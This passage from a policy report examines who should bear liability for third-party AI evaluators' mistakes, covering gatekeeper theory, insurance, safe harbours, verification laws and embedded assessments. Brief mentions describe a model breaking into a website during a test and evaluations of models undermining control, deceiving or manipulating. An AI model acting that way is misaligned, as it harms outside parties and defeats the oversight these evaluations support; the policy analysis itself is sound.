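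An AI evaluator can act as a gatekeeper if the law or a major customer requires its report before release. If the developer can release the model without the report, refusing to provide one achieves little. The evaluator could warn the public instead, but *Beyond Liability* (Cunningham, 2007) treats that as whistleblowing rather than gatekeeping, because a gatekeeper usually keeps its findings confidential. If the evaluator has also signed a non-disclosure agreement, it may be unable either to block the release or to warn the public. The gatekeeper argument for leaving evaluators liable would therefore be stronger if governments made evaluations mandatory.

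According to Hamdani's *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003), liable gatekeepers monitor their clients more closely but also raise their prices to cover the risk. If they can't tell honest clients from dishonest ones, the higher price may drive away only the honest ones. Something similar could happen in AI. A developer with a dangerous model might pay a great deal for a clean report, while a developer with a harmless one decides that the evaluation isn't worth the money. If the government covered the liability, prices would stay down, but evaluators would lose the financial reason to look closely.

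The liable party may also respond by promising less. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists as a known flaw of the system that gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. Cunningham gives the example of auditors, who have long resisted any commitment to detect fraud, and says gatekeepers fear that showing they can do a task will make them liable when they fail at it. An AI evaluator could similarly protect itself by reporting the score on one test and declining to give an opinion on whether the developer's safety practices are adequate. Liability would then produce narrower reports instead of more careful ones. If evaluators are already avoiding broad audits for this reason, public cover could improve what they offer.

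Cunningham's answer is to reward gatekeepers for good work. In the worked example, a bonus of £2.5 million for each confirmed danger would give the firm the same incentive to test thoroughly as a £2.5 million loss for each miss. A reward works even for a firm with no assets. However, it would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate what they find, so someone else would have to confirm each danger before the money was paid.

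If public cover had simple eligibility conditions, such as following a fixed checklist, evaluators would have little financial reason to do anything that wasn't on the list. Tuch identified a similar weakness in a proposal to give gatekeepers immunity from certain lawsuits if they reported suspicions about a client to a regulator. Tuch warned that broad immunity would give a bank that had reported its suspicions less reason to keep investigating, while under narrow immunity the duty to report might only add to the bank's costs.

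Supporters of gatekeeper liability can point to the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Coffee argues in *Understanding Enron* that gatekeepers' expected liability for going along with managers' misbehaviour had fallen during the 1990s, before the energy company Enron collapsed. But Tuch stresses that gatekeeper liability is worth having only if combining it with wrongdoers' own liability prevents wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. For AI, the obvious alternative is to rely on the liability of the developer, which usually has far more money than the evaluator and decides whether to release the model.

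### Weil's case for insuring developers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, starts from the developer's liability. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he criticises proposals in which developers choose and pay independent verification organisations, private bodies that certify them against safety goals set by government. He argues that competition will make these organisations lenient, because a developer can take its business to whichever is easiest to satisfy. Government could withdraw the licences of lax verifiers, but that would require technical expertise, and the reason for using private verifiers was that government lacked it.

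Weil would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer, set safety conditions and keep monitoring it, or hire an independent firm to do the evaluation. It would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk, and lose the client if it overestimated it. Government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which it can do without evaluating AI models itself.

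Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation founded in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Today, manufacturers pay for the tests, which looks like the conflict of interest that Weil criticises. He argues that the arrangement still works because buyers are usually the ones at risk, so they demand safe products. But much of the risk from advanced AI falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. He finds a closer model for AI in car insurance, where insurers pay for accidents and fund an institute that rates vehicles for safety.

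Weil writes about developers and the organisations that verify them, not about public cover for evaluators. His reasoning still supports the objection in one respect, because he wants somebody with money at stake to judge the quality of an evaluation, and flat public cover would leave both the evaluator and private insurers without that stake.

But in his scheme that somebody is the developer's insurer, so the evaluator's own liability matters less. In our example, an insurer covering the developer for £5 million would pay £150,000 more for the thorough test, since it lowers expected claims by £300,000. This would be true even if the evaluator had no assets, as long as the insurer could tell the two tests apart. Public cover for evaluators might then do little harm, provided that the developer's insurer couldn't sue a covered evaluator to recover what it had paid. If it could, the state would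 bear the developer's risk, and the insurer would have less reason to choose its evaluator carefully.

Weil also disputes that insurers need a record of past losses to set a price. Insurers sold cyber insurance while data on losses was still accumulating, and the German insurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. When insurers have little evidence, he says, they can charge more. That is a reasonable answer for developers, which raise tens of billions of dollars and can pay the higher price, but it is less help to small evaluators, which could hardly afford the same increase.

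Weil concedes that premiums will not reflect the risk of an extreme catastrophe. An insurer that could never pay for one is judgment-proof too, and has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones, and he accepts that public money could cover losses beyond what private insurers can bear. Shavell, in *A General Rationale for a Governmental Role*, argues more broadly that even well-functioning private markets will leave very large risks partly uncovered, so government relief after a disaster can make people better off overall. However, a government could pay that relief directly to victims and still make a careless evaluator pay as much as it could afford.

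### Do insurers reduce harm?

The objection assumes that private insurers would be better than a public scheme at keeping evaluators careful. Scholars disagree about how well insurers do this in other fields. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in an article for the Cato Institute, argue that insurance can reduce moral hazard because insurers supply both a reason to prevent harm and the knowledge of how to do it. Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, describe tools that insurers use against moral hazard, including in policies for lawyers, who, like evaluators, sell expert judgement. An insurer of AI evaluators would first have to acquire the relevant knowledge, probably by hiring from the same few hundred specialists as the evaluators.

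Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will set AI premiums that lead companies to reduce risk. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that insurers can reduce overall harm when the people they cover were taking too little care before they were insured. For example, a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but has no financial reason to count that benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole street does. Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, although he completed the underlying research before he joined.

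Trout's strongest example is nuclear power, where insurers inspect plants and rate their safety. By the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved roughly right, while the latest government report at the time put it at one in 20,000. He also credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve workplace injury rates in the United States between 1926 and 1945, after new laws made employers clearly liable. Technology and working practices also changed in those years, so the fall doesn't show how much the insurers contributed.

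Trout argues that even crude premiums can be useful. A premium based only on the size of a company's operations gives the company no reason to be careful, but it still discourages excessive activity. This makes sense for AI developers, but it could be harmful for evaluators, because a premium charged on each evaluation would discourage the testing that governments want to increase. Private insurance therefore depends more on insurers' ability to recognise good work when it covers evaluators than when it covers developers.

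Insurers can also reduce their own losses without reducing harm. Trout reports that after some cyberattacks, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, so that no evidence of negligence would exist. The company was then less likely to lose a lawsuit but also less likely to fix its security. An insurer that treated AI evaluators this way would prevent them from learning from their mistakes. Trout thinks only transparency rules and clearer liability can solve this problem.

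Public or private cover can also change how victims and courts behave. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a research memo on insurance for developers, describes these effects, drawing on a 2003 paper by Christopher Parsons. People are more likely to sue a defendant who can pay. In one study the memo cites, courts dismissed a larger share of shareholder lawsuits after companies had to disclose what they paid for directors' insurance, which suggests that the information attracted weak cases. Judges may also be more willing to recognise new duties when an insurer will bear the cost, although the memo finds little firm evidence of this.

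An evaluator with £1 million is hardly worth suing for £5 million, but it would become worth suing if the state took on its liability. Some of the extra claims would come from people with good cases who would otherwise have received nothing, and others would be weak cases brought in the hope of a settlement. Either way, a government that estimated its costs from the number of lawsuits against uninsured evaluators would probably set aside too little.

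### When the government pays for errors it should be finding

Public cover creates a further conflict of interest if the body that pays for evaluators' errors is also best placed to find them. A government AI security institute may be the only outside organisation with the access, staff and computing power to repeat a private evaluator's test. The institute would gain by finding a mistake before a model is released, because correcting it could prevent a claim. But if the model had already done harm, proof of the mistake could cost the institute millions. A single £5 million payment would take more than 7% of the UK institute's annual funding of £66 million.

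This could affect officials' work even if they never lied. They could decide not to repeat a doubtful test, or they could classify its results as confidential. They might also be slow to publish guidance on good evaluation practice, since a claimant could use it to show that a covered evaluator had fallen short. A private insurer has a similar reason to avoid discovering fault after a loss, as the cyberattack cases show, but it does not usually set official standards or advise ministers on whether evaluators are reliable.

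No public body is known to have concealed an AI evaluator's error to avoid paying for it. The UK institute published an account of its own July 2026 testing incident even though it might have owed compensation if the investigation had found real-world harm. An institute might be less open if it were certain to owe a large sum. Paying claims from the national treasury and giving investigations to a separate body would reduce the conflict of interest, though ministers would still be responsible for the payments and any embarrassment. Courts could decide disputed claims independently, but a victim would first need evidence that the evaluator had been careless, and the institute might be the only one to have it.

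## Ways to protect evaluators without public money

A government could accept that liability keeps evaluators away from useful work but refuse to make taxpayers cover that liability. Instead, the law can reduce what evaluators owe, or AI companies can pay on their behalf. For notified bodies, Article 31(9) of the EU law already makes private insurance the default and state cover the exception.

The table uses the earlier example, in which an evaluator with $2 million runs a faulty test that does $40 million of damage to an outside company. It assumes that the company has no claim against the developer.

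| Option | Claims it deals with | Who bears the $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour promised by the developer | The developer's own claims against people who test its models | The evaluator pays $2 million and the victim bears $38 million |
| Legal cap of $1 million | The part of any claim above the cap | The evaluator pays $1 million and the victim bears $39 million |
| Defence for following a recognised standard | Claims that the evaluator was careless | The victim, if the evaluator followed the standard |
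| Indemnity from the developer | Outsiders' claims | The developer |
| Fund paid for by AI companies | Outsiders' claims, if the fund covers damages | The companies that contribute |

### Safe harbours for good-faith testing

Many researchers test AI models without a contract. They open an ordinary account and try to make the model misbehave, which the developer's terms of service often forbid. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of seven large developers and found that none fully protected this work. A researcher could lose the account or face a lawsuit. Several companies offered legal protection to people who reported conventional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, but generally not to researchers who showed that a model would help build a cyberweapon. Meta also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide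 who was acting in good faith.

Klyman and colleagues want developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer agrees not to sue people for good-faith testing, including under American laws against hacking and breaking digital locks. Under a technical safe harbour, it agrees not to suspend or restrict vetted researchers' accounts. Both promises apply only to researchers who obey the law and report flaws responsibly. If developers won't make them voluntarily, Klyman and colleagues want governments to impose them.

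Some developers have partly protected evaluators. OpenAI widened its safe harbour after seeing an early draft of the underlying study, and Anthropic began paying people who found new ways around its models' safeguards. But the legal threat is real. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

A safe harbour of this kind costs taxpayers nothing because the developer gives up its own claims. It binds only the developer, so the owner of the website that a model broke into during Irregular's test could still sue Irregular. It also does little for an evaluator such as METR, whose work under a non-disclosure agreement depends on that agreement and not on the public terms of service.

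One objection to a safe harbour is that criminals will pose as researchers. Klyman and colleagues reply that claiming protection isn't enough to get it, since a court can check afterwards whether the person met the conditions. This answers the objection but weakens the protection, because a small evaluator may have to hire lawyers to prove that it qualified, and legal fees were a large part of what it feared. Approval in advance would be more useful to a small evaluator, and Klyman and colleagues suggest that impartial outsiders could review applications for account protection.

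Brundage and colleagues would extend safe harbours to auditors who work with developers' confidential information. They worry that auditors will turn down the highest-risk systems, where independent scrutiny is most valuable. Their safe harbour would cover good-faith testing under rules the parties had disclosed beforehand. An auditor would lose it by misusing sensitive information or breaking other laws. Developers could immediately write similar commitments into their contracts, along with a promise not to retaliate over critical findings.

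It is less clear which claims this safe harbour should block. Brundage and colleagues' examples concern developers, such as a company that sues over a harsh report. But they also warn of a gap in which neither developer nor auditor is liable for harm, and there would be no such gap if injured outsiders could still sue the auditor. The most natural reading is that a law could protect a careful auditor even from outsiders, as long as the developer stayed liable for whatever the audit covered. The victim could then sue only the developer, which would bear the loss.

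Auditors with less to fear from lawsuits would need another reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit that supervises company auditors. The new body would inspect AI auditors' work and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. Unlike a lawsuit, an inspection doesn't require an injured person who can prove causation. But the body would need specialists who could recognise a poor evaluation, and Brundage and colleagues expect that passing the necessary laws could take time.

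### Caps and recognised standards

The evaluator and the developer can agree in their contract to cap damages, but the cap would limit only the developer's claims. Capping what an evaluator owes to people outside the contract generally requires a law.

A cap is attractive mainly because it could make private insurance affordable. For the twenty evaluators with five claim-free years, a cautious insurer had to allow for an expected loss of $1.2 million each per year. A $5 million cap would cut that figure to $150,000. The insurer would still know little about how often claims will arise, but it would no longer have to guess how large they could be.

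The level of the cap also affects how much care the evaluator takes. In the moral hazard example, a firm runs the thorough test only if it stands to lose at least £2.5 million from missing a danger. With a £3 million cap, a wealthy firm still tests thoroughly, and its average profit rises from £50,000 to £130,000 per evaluation. With a £1 million cap, the same firm would choose the basic test, as a firm with only £1 million in assets does. Neither cap changes anything for a firm with only £1 million, because it could never have paid more.

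The firm's extra £80,000 comes from victims. If a miss causes £5 million of damage, the £3 million cap leaves them £2 million short. When a released model does the harm, a supporter of the cap could fairly reply that victims can claim the rest from the developer, which has more money and decided to release the model. This reply is weaker when the damage happens during a test, because the developer may have had no part in the evaluator's mistake.

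A law could instead protect evaluators who follow a recognised standard. This would shift less of the loss away from evaluators than a cap would, since a careful evaluator already owes nothing under a negligence rule. The benefit is that evaluators would know before starting what a court would accept as reasonable care, and could ask a judge to dismiss a weak case early.

The outcome then depends on which test the standard requires. If it requires the thorough test, a firm that follows it still misses dangers that cause £200,000 of damage per evaluation on average, and victims can't recover that from the firm. If it accepts the basic test, the firm has no legal reason to do more, and the average damage rises to £500,000. Brundage and colleagues warn that traditional standards change over years while AI capabilities change within months, so a standard that first required the thorough test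 could soon accept the equivalent of the basic one. They also expect people to work towards whatever a standard measures, at the expense of the safety it was meant to produce.

Standards for evaluators' disclosures are easier to write. Brundage and colleagues cite one, AEF-1, which covers who the evaluator is, what it examined, and what limits it faced on access and publication. A court could check most of this from documents. But a defence based on AEF-1 alone would protect an evaluator that did poor work and was honest about it.

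### Making AI companies pay

A developer can promise to pay any damages that its evaluator owes to outsiders. The victim gets compensated, the evaluator stays solvent, and the loss falls on the company that profits from the model. As with a direct indemnity from the state, the developer has to pay on the evaluator's behalf, not just reimburse it. The promise doesn't cover claims by the developer itself, such as a lawsuit over a leaked secret, so the evaluator also needs the developer to waive or cap those.

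Large developers can afford this. A bill before the US Congress treats a developer as "very large" only if, among other things, it has spent over $10 billion on AI development in three years, and a $40 million claim would be less than 0.4% of that. If a released model causes the harm, the promise may cost the developer almost nothing extra, since the victims would probably have sued the developer anyway, but damage done during tests would be a new cost.

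An indemnity from the developer makes the evaluator more dependent on the company it examines. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the same indemnity in every evaluation contract and forbidding developers to withdraw it after a critical report. But the law could not make a bankrupt developer pay. An indemnity from PIP, for example, would have been little use to TÜV Rheinland after the implant manufacturer went into liquidation. AI evaluators could face the same problem, because victims have most reason to sue them when the developer has no money left.

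A fund supported by many companies would survive the failure of one of them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading developers each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. It estimates this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund and would choose and pay the assessors, so that no developer could reward a lenient one. A randomised trial with pollution auditors in India tested a similar arrangement.

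The fund that Koivula and Tlaie describe would pay for assessments but not damages. But their argument starts with a case where one organisation handled both inspection and insurance. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first of the TÜV testing companies. An AI fund could do both too. If it paid for its assessors' mistakes, it would have a strong reason to choose careful assessors, and it could compare their work across several developers.

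Five companies would contribute between $50 million and $250 million a year in total, so one $40 million claim could use up between a sixth and four-fifths of a year's income. The fund would need a reserve, a limit on each payment, or its own insurance. If contributions were based on spending, a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one of the same size, and companies might resent paying for damage linked to a competitor's model. If contributions were voluntary, companies could stop paying after the first large claim, so a fund that covered damages would probably need a law requiring contributions.

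### What verification laws do for the verifier

Several American legislatures have considered measures on independent verification organisations (IVOs). Weil criticises IVOs because developers would usually choose and pay them. The measures also affect liability, but a law that protects a developer because a verifier approved its model may not protect the verifier.

California's SB 813 started as protection for developers. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill as an "immunity shield" against claims for personal injury and property damage caused by AI models that a private body had certified. People harmed by a certified model would have borne losses they could otherwise have tried to recover from its developer. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer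 Attorneys of California.

SB 813 became law, although Weil's 2026 essay treats it as a failure. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records final votes on 30 August 2026 of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, and the governor approved the bill on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By then the bill had changed a good deal. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an IVO in July 2026 as an AI auditor that a state agency has designated for its expertise. The bill covers audits that either check compliance with state law or follow an "advanced safety standard". If California develops demanding standards of this kind, courts may use them to judge whether an auditor was careless, even if no law requires them to.

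Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The act replaces an earlier version of the pilot in Senate Bill 5, which the governor signed on 27 May 2026, as Data Privacy + Security Insider reported. Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) notes that a Senate amendment removed a "safe harbor program" from Senate Bill 5 and added the pilot.

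Under the current version, a developer sued for injury or property damage can offer as evidence that an IVO verified its model. The evidence has to concern a harm within the scope that the state approved, and a developer can't use it after acting recklessly, misleading the IVO or ignoring a correction that the IVO required. The evidence doesn't guarantee that the developer will win, and the developer can't use it against the state's enforcement actions.

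The section that creates the pilot contains nothing about the IVO's own liability, so ordinary law applies. This could leave an IVO worse off than if the pilot had never existed. A developer that cites the verification in its defence draws attention to the IVO that provided it. If the court decides that the developer reasonably relied on the IVO, the injured person may sue the IVO next. The state can also suspend or remove an IVO whose faulty methods contributed to harm, so it could lose both a lawsuit and its state approval over the same mistake, with no cap, fund or immunity to protect it.

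Virginia has gone no further than telling a state commission to study the IVO model, according to Weil.

The most generous protection for verifiers is in a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which members of both parties introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require each very large developer to hire a federally licensed IVO, which would assess how well the developer manages catastrophic risk and report at least every six months. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

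Under the bill, a licensed IVO would be immune from federal and state claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk materialises in a model it assessed. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. On the most natural reading, the $40 million accident falls far below that threshold, as do most leaked secrets and broken contracts. An evaluator with $2 million would be protected from a $2 billion claim it could never have paid, but a $40 million claim could still bankrupt it. The immunity would be more valuable to a large accounting or testing company, which has assets to protect and might otherwise stay out of the market.

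The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. Anyone suing would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and couldn't demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that had met its legal duties and followed all the government's applicable rules, guidelines and recommendations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The exception doesn't cover property damage, so if an IVO knowingly approved a dangerous model and the resulting cyberattack destroyed $5 billion of property but injured nobody, the owners would have no claim against the IVO.

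Victims could still sue the developer, because the bill doesn't give developers the same immunity, so it mostly avoids the gap that Brundage and colleagues warned about. The immunity also appears to stop the developer from recovering its losses from the IVO, which leaves the developer to pay all the damages. But a developer counts as very large once it has more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, along with its spending on AI. A disaster could easily cost more than such a company can pay, and the bill creates no fund for uncompensated victims.

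The bill relies on licensing instead of lawsuits to hold IVOs accountable. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That gives the IVO a good reason to report problems, and perhaps to report trivial ones to protect itself. The bill also forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything in their reports, but the fines in the same part of the bill apply only to developers.

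Many existing evaluators would get no protection from the bill. It separately requires large developers, a category with a lower threshold, to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety policies, but it gives those auditors no immunity. An organisation that voluntarily tests a model before release, as METR does, would also have no immunity unless it obtained a licence and did the testing as an IVO assessment. Specialists such as SecureBio might take part as subcontractors. The bill imposes the IVO's duties on subcontractors for the work they do, but the immunity clause mentions only IVOs, so a court would have to decide whether it also protected subcontractors.

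The sponsors apparently thought protecting verifiers was important from the start, since a June 2026 draft already contained a liability shield for them, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. The bill would also require Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, to report every year on how many IVOs hold licences, whether they can meet demand, and what keeps others from entering the market. Those reports could show whether new verifiers still stay away after Congress removes their largest liability, though the first could take up to a year after the bill becomes law.

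## Does liability keep evaluators out?

Public cover would bring in more evaluators only if liability is now keeping some away. Good evidence would be an evaluator that turned down a contract, an insurer that refused to insure one, or a harsh indemnity clause that an evaluator had no choice but to sign. Thurnherr, Ema, Brundage and their colleagues all raise the concern, but they are mostly predicting how evaluators will behave.

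Actual cases would be hard to see from outside, though. Evaluators negotiate their contracts privately, and a firm that decides against entering the field leaves no record of its reasons. An evaluator that can't get insurance has little reason to say so. Complaints from people already in the field are easier to find.

### Barriers that people in the field describe

Three recent inquiries looked at what holds back AI "assurance", a broad term for testing, auditing and certifying AI systems. For the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), officials used an economic study of the market and held roundtables with industry, regulators and assurance firms. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, including people who had evaluated models for developers. *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* is about why so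 few organisations pay for independent checks. It comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups. A later report in the same series, Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, summarises the barriers described in *Demand and Incentives*.

| Inquiry | Main barriers | Where liability comes in |
|---|---|---|
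| UK government | Unclear quality of services, scarce skills, poor access to information, too little joint research | Not among the barriers |
| Groves and colleagues | No agreed scope for the work, weak standards, certificates of doubtful value, low demand | A reason for clients to buy assurance |
| Partnership on AI | Limited awareness of risk, fragmented regulation, restricted access to AI systems | A source of demand, and a risk that insurance can cover |

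Evaluators' own liability is not among the main barriers in any of the three. When liability comes up, it is mostly as a source of work for evaluators. One person whom Groves and colleagues interviewed described the job as reassuring client companies that "their liability will be fine". Two others thought companies had too little reason to buy assurance without pressure from regulation and liability. If they are right, a law that shields developers from lawsuits could leave evaluators with fewer customers.

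Liability is also connected to evaluators' access to information, though less obviously. The UK government found that companies may withhold information an assessor needs because they want to protect commercial secrets. Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, also says that companies' fear of exposing proprietary systems is one reason for low demand. A company might share more with an evaluator that could compensate it for a leak. Public cover would help only if it covered developers' own claims, which may be the ones a government is least willing to cover.

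These inquiries could have missed evaluators deterred by liability. Groves and colleagues interviewed people who already worked in the field or knew it well, so they were unlikely to meet anyone whom the fear of lawsuits had kept out. Partnership on AI asked mainly about buyers, so a shortage of sellers was unlikely to come up. All three inquiries cover ordinary business uses of AI as well as frontier models, and checking a recruitment tool for bias doesn't carry the risk that the tool will break into somebody's website. The British market had over 524 companies in 2024, but independent assessors were a relatively small part of it.

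Even so, weak demand would limit what public cover could achieve. At a workshop in Glasgow that Pratt describes, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. Of 76 respondents asked which measures for raising demand looked most promising, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, such as incident reports. Fewer chose promoting insurance or a legal safe harbour, although that safe harbour would have protected AI systems that had passed an assessment, not the assessors. If developers offer ten contracts a year and twelve evaluators already want them, covering the liability of a thirteenth adds no evaluations unless it lowers the price enough for developers to buy more.

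Large firms can also dominate a market for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, were so demanding to organise that only very large organisations could do them, and that the four biggest accounting firms had largely taken over the work. Public liability cover would not have changed this, because it would not have made the audits easier to organise.

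### What evaluators can insure

A developer may refuse to hire an uninsured evaluator, whatever the evaluator thinks of the risk. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, business customers routinely turn away suppliers that can't prove they have the relevant insurance. But insurers in the United States are pulling back from AI. More than 60 of them asked in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from their policies, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests to exclude AI-related damage.

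Insurers can also use standard wording to exclude claims involving generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts model policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. A claim over a careless evaluation report would normally fall under professional indemnity insurance (called professional liability insurance in America), so these exclusions don't remove the cover an evaluator needs most. They could matter if a model under test damaged another company's equipment.

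Professional policies may also start to exclude AI. CSIS notes that most current policies were written before generative AI became widespread, and that the industry generally agrees they cover it. It expects exclusions to become common from the next round of renewals. An AI exclusion would hurt evaluators far more than most professionals. An accountant who uses a chatbot to draft letters would lose a small part of her cover, while an organisation that only tests AI models might lose nearly all of it.

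A specialist market has started to fill the gap. CFC, an insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. The highest limits are between $25 million and $50 million per customer, so only the most generous policies would fully cover the $40 million accident in the earlier example. The market is also tiny. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, from the trade publication Insurance Thought Leadership, calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability policies "immaterial". These products are mainly for businesses that build or use AI, and an insurer might find an evaluator either easier or harder to cover. A small evaluator therefore can't tell from market-wide figures what a broker would quote for its own work.

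Armilla began as an AI evaluation platform in 2021 and launched AI liability insurance in April 2025, its representative Philip Dawson told an event organised by the British trade association techUK (2026). Armilla therefore took on liability deliberately, as a business, and now loses money if it insures a system that it has judged too leniently, which is the kind of incentive that Weil wants. But Insurance Thought Leadership objects that an evaluator's data stops being independent once the evaluator is also the insurer, and other insurers would find it difficult to rely on that data when setting their own prices.

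Insurers are retreating from AI risks largely because they can't tell careful AI users from careless ones. CSIS assesses generative AI against nine conditions that insurers have used for over four decades to decide whether they can insure a new risk. Generative AI fails three outright: the largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will happen, and the insurer knows much less than the customer. An insurer often can't see which models a customer runs, or whether the safety controls the customer describes exist.

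CSIS would reduce this last problem by having governments license independent verification organisations, whose findings insurers could use. But if evaluators themselves need insurance before they can take on work, they will be waiting for insurers while insurers wait for them to supply reliable information about AI. Partnership on AI describes a similar dependence, since it expects insurance to increase demand for assurance eventually but thinks the assurance field has to develop first. Temporary public cover could break this circular dependence. This is probably the best economic argument from the insurance market for the Oxford proposal, but it needs evidence that insurers are turning evaluators away, and their retreat from AI users doesn't show that. CSIS also recommends a federal backstop, but for catastrophic AI losses that private insurers can't absorb, not for evaluators' mistakes.

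CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. If insurance for evaluators developed at that pace, two to four years of public cover would end long before private insurers were ready. It may develop faster, because insurers could adapt the professional indemnity policies they already sell to many kinds of consultant.

### Evaluators who took on riskier work

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed outside evaluators, known as embedded assessors, to work inside the company. Embedded assessors see more secrets than someone who tests a finished model from outside, and they can do more damage by mistake. If fear of liability were a strong deterrent, evaluators should have held back from this work.

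OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations that agreed to take part: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will look at training, tests and models in use inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project in which staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

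Public argument about this work was mainly about access. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which the evaluator Apollo Research published nearly seven weeks before announcing its pilot, argued that testing only the final version of a model misses dangers that arise earlier, including while the developer uses the model internally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

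In the negotiations, Apollo won OpenAI's agreement that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this agreement as an essential part of the pilot. It is slight evidence against the idea that evaluators have to accept whatever terms a developer offers, although Apollo is one of the best-known evaluators and a newcomer would have less bargaining power.

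It is harder to tell who would pay if an embedded assessor leaked a secret or disrupted a training run. OpenAI sets out its protocols under headings that include scope, a secure workplace, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication, but no heading covers liability or indemnity.

Several things could therefore explain why the four organisations took part. OpenAI may have promised to cover their liability, or they may have their own insurance. They may also have gone ahead with neither, as some contractors at American hazardous-waste sites did. An organisation with few assets has little to lose from a lawsuit, and staff who think the work is urgent may accept the risk anyway. In any case, liability didn't stop the four from taking on more sensitive work without a public scheme. But all four were already established, so the pilot can't show whether liability deters newcomers.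 And if OpenAI did promise to cover them, that may have increased the dependence that public cover is meant to prevent.

### The UK's cover for cladding assessors

The British government has already done something close to what the Oxford memo suggests, for people who assess the outer walls of blocks of flats. In 2017 a fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. Mortgage lenders then wanted evidence about the walls of other tall buildings before lending on their flats. RICS, the professional body for surveyors, and two lenders' associations created the EWS1 form, on which an expert records whether a building's cladding is likely to need work.

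An EWS1 assessor is much like an AI evaluator. People who never hired the assessor rely on the form, though no law requires it and it isn't a safety certificate. If an assessor wrongly passes a wall, replacing the cladding could cost many times the fee. Insurers had become reluctant to cover this work. When the scheme opened, the UK government's *EWS1 Professional Indemnity Insurance (PII) Scheme* said assessors were still struggling to buy suitable insurance, which made the forms hard to get and held up sales.

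In this case, officials could see that a lack of insurance was stopping the work, because customers were waiting, there were qualified people to do it, and flat owners who couldn't sell were complaining to their members of Parliament. Nobody has documented AI developers in a similar position, wanting an independent evaluation but unable to find an insured evaluator.

#### How the scheme worked

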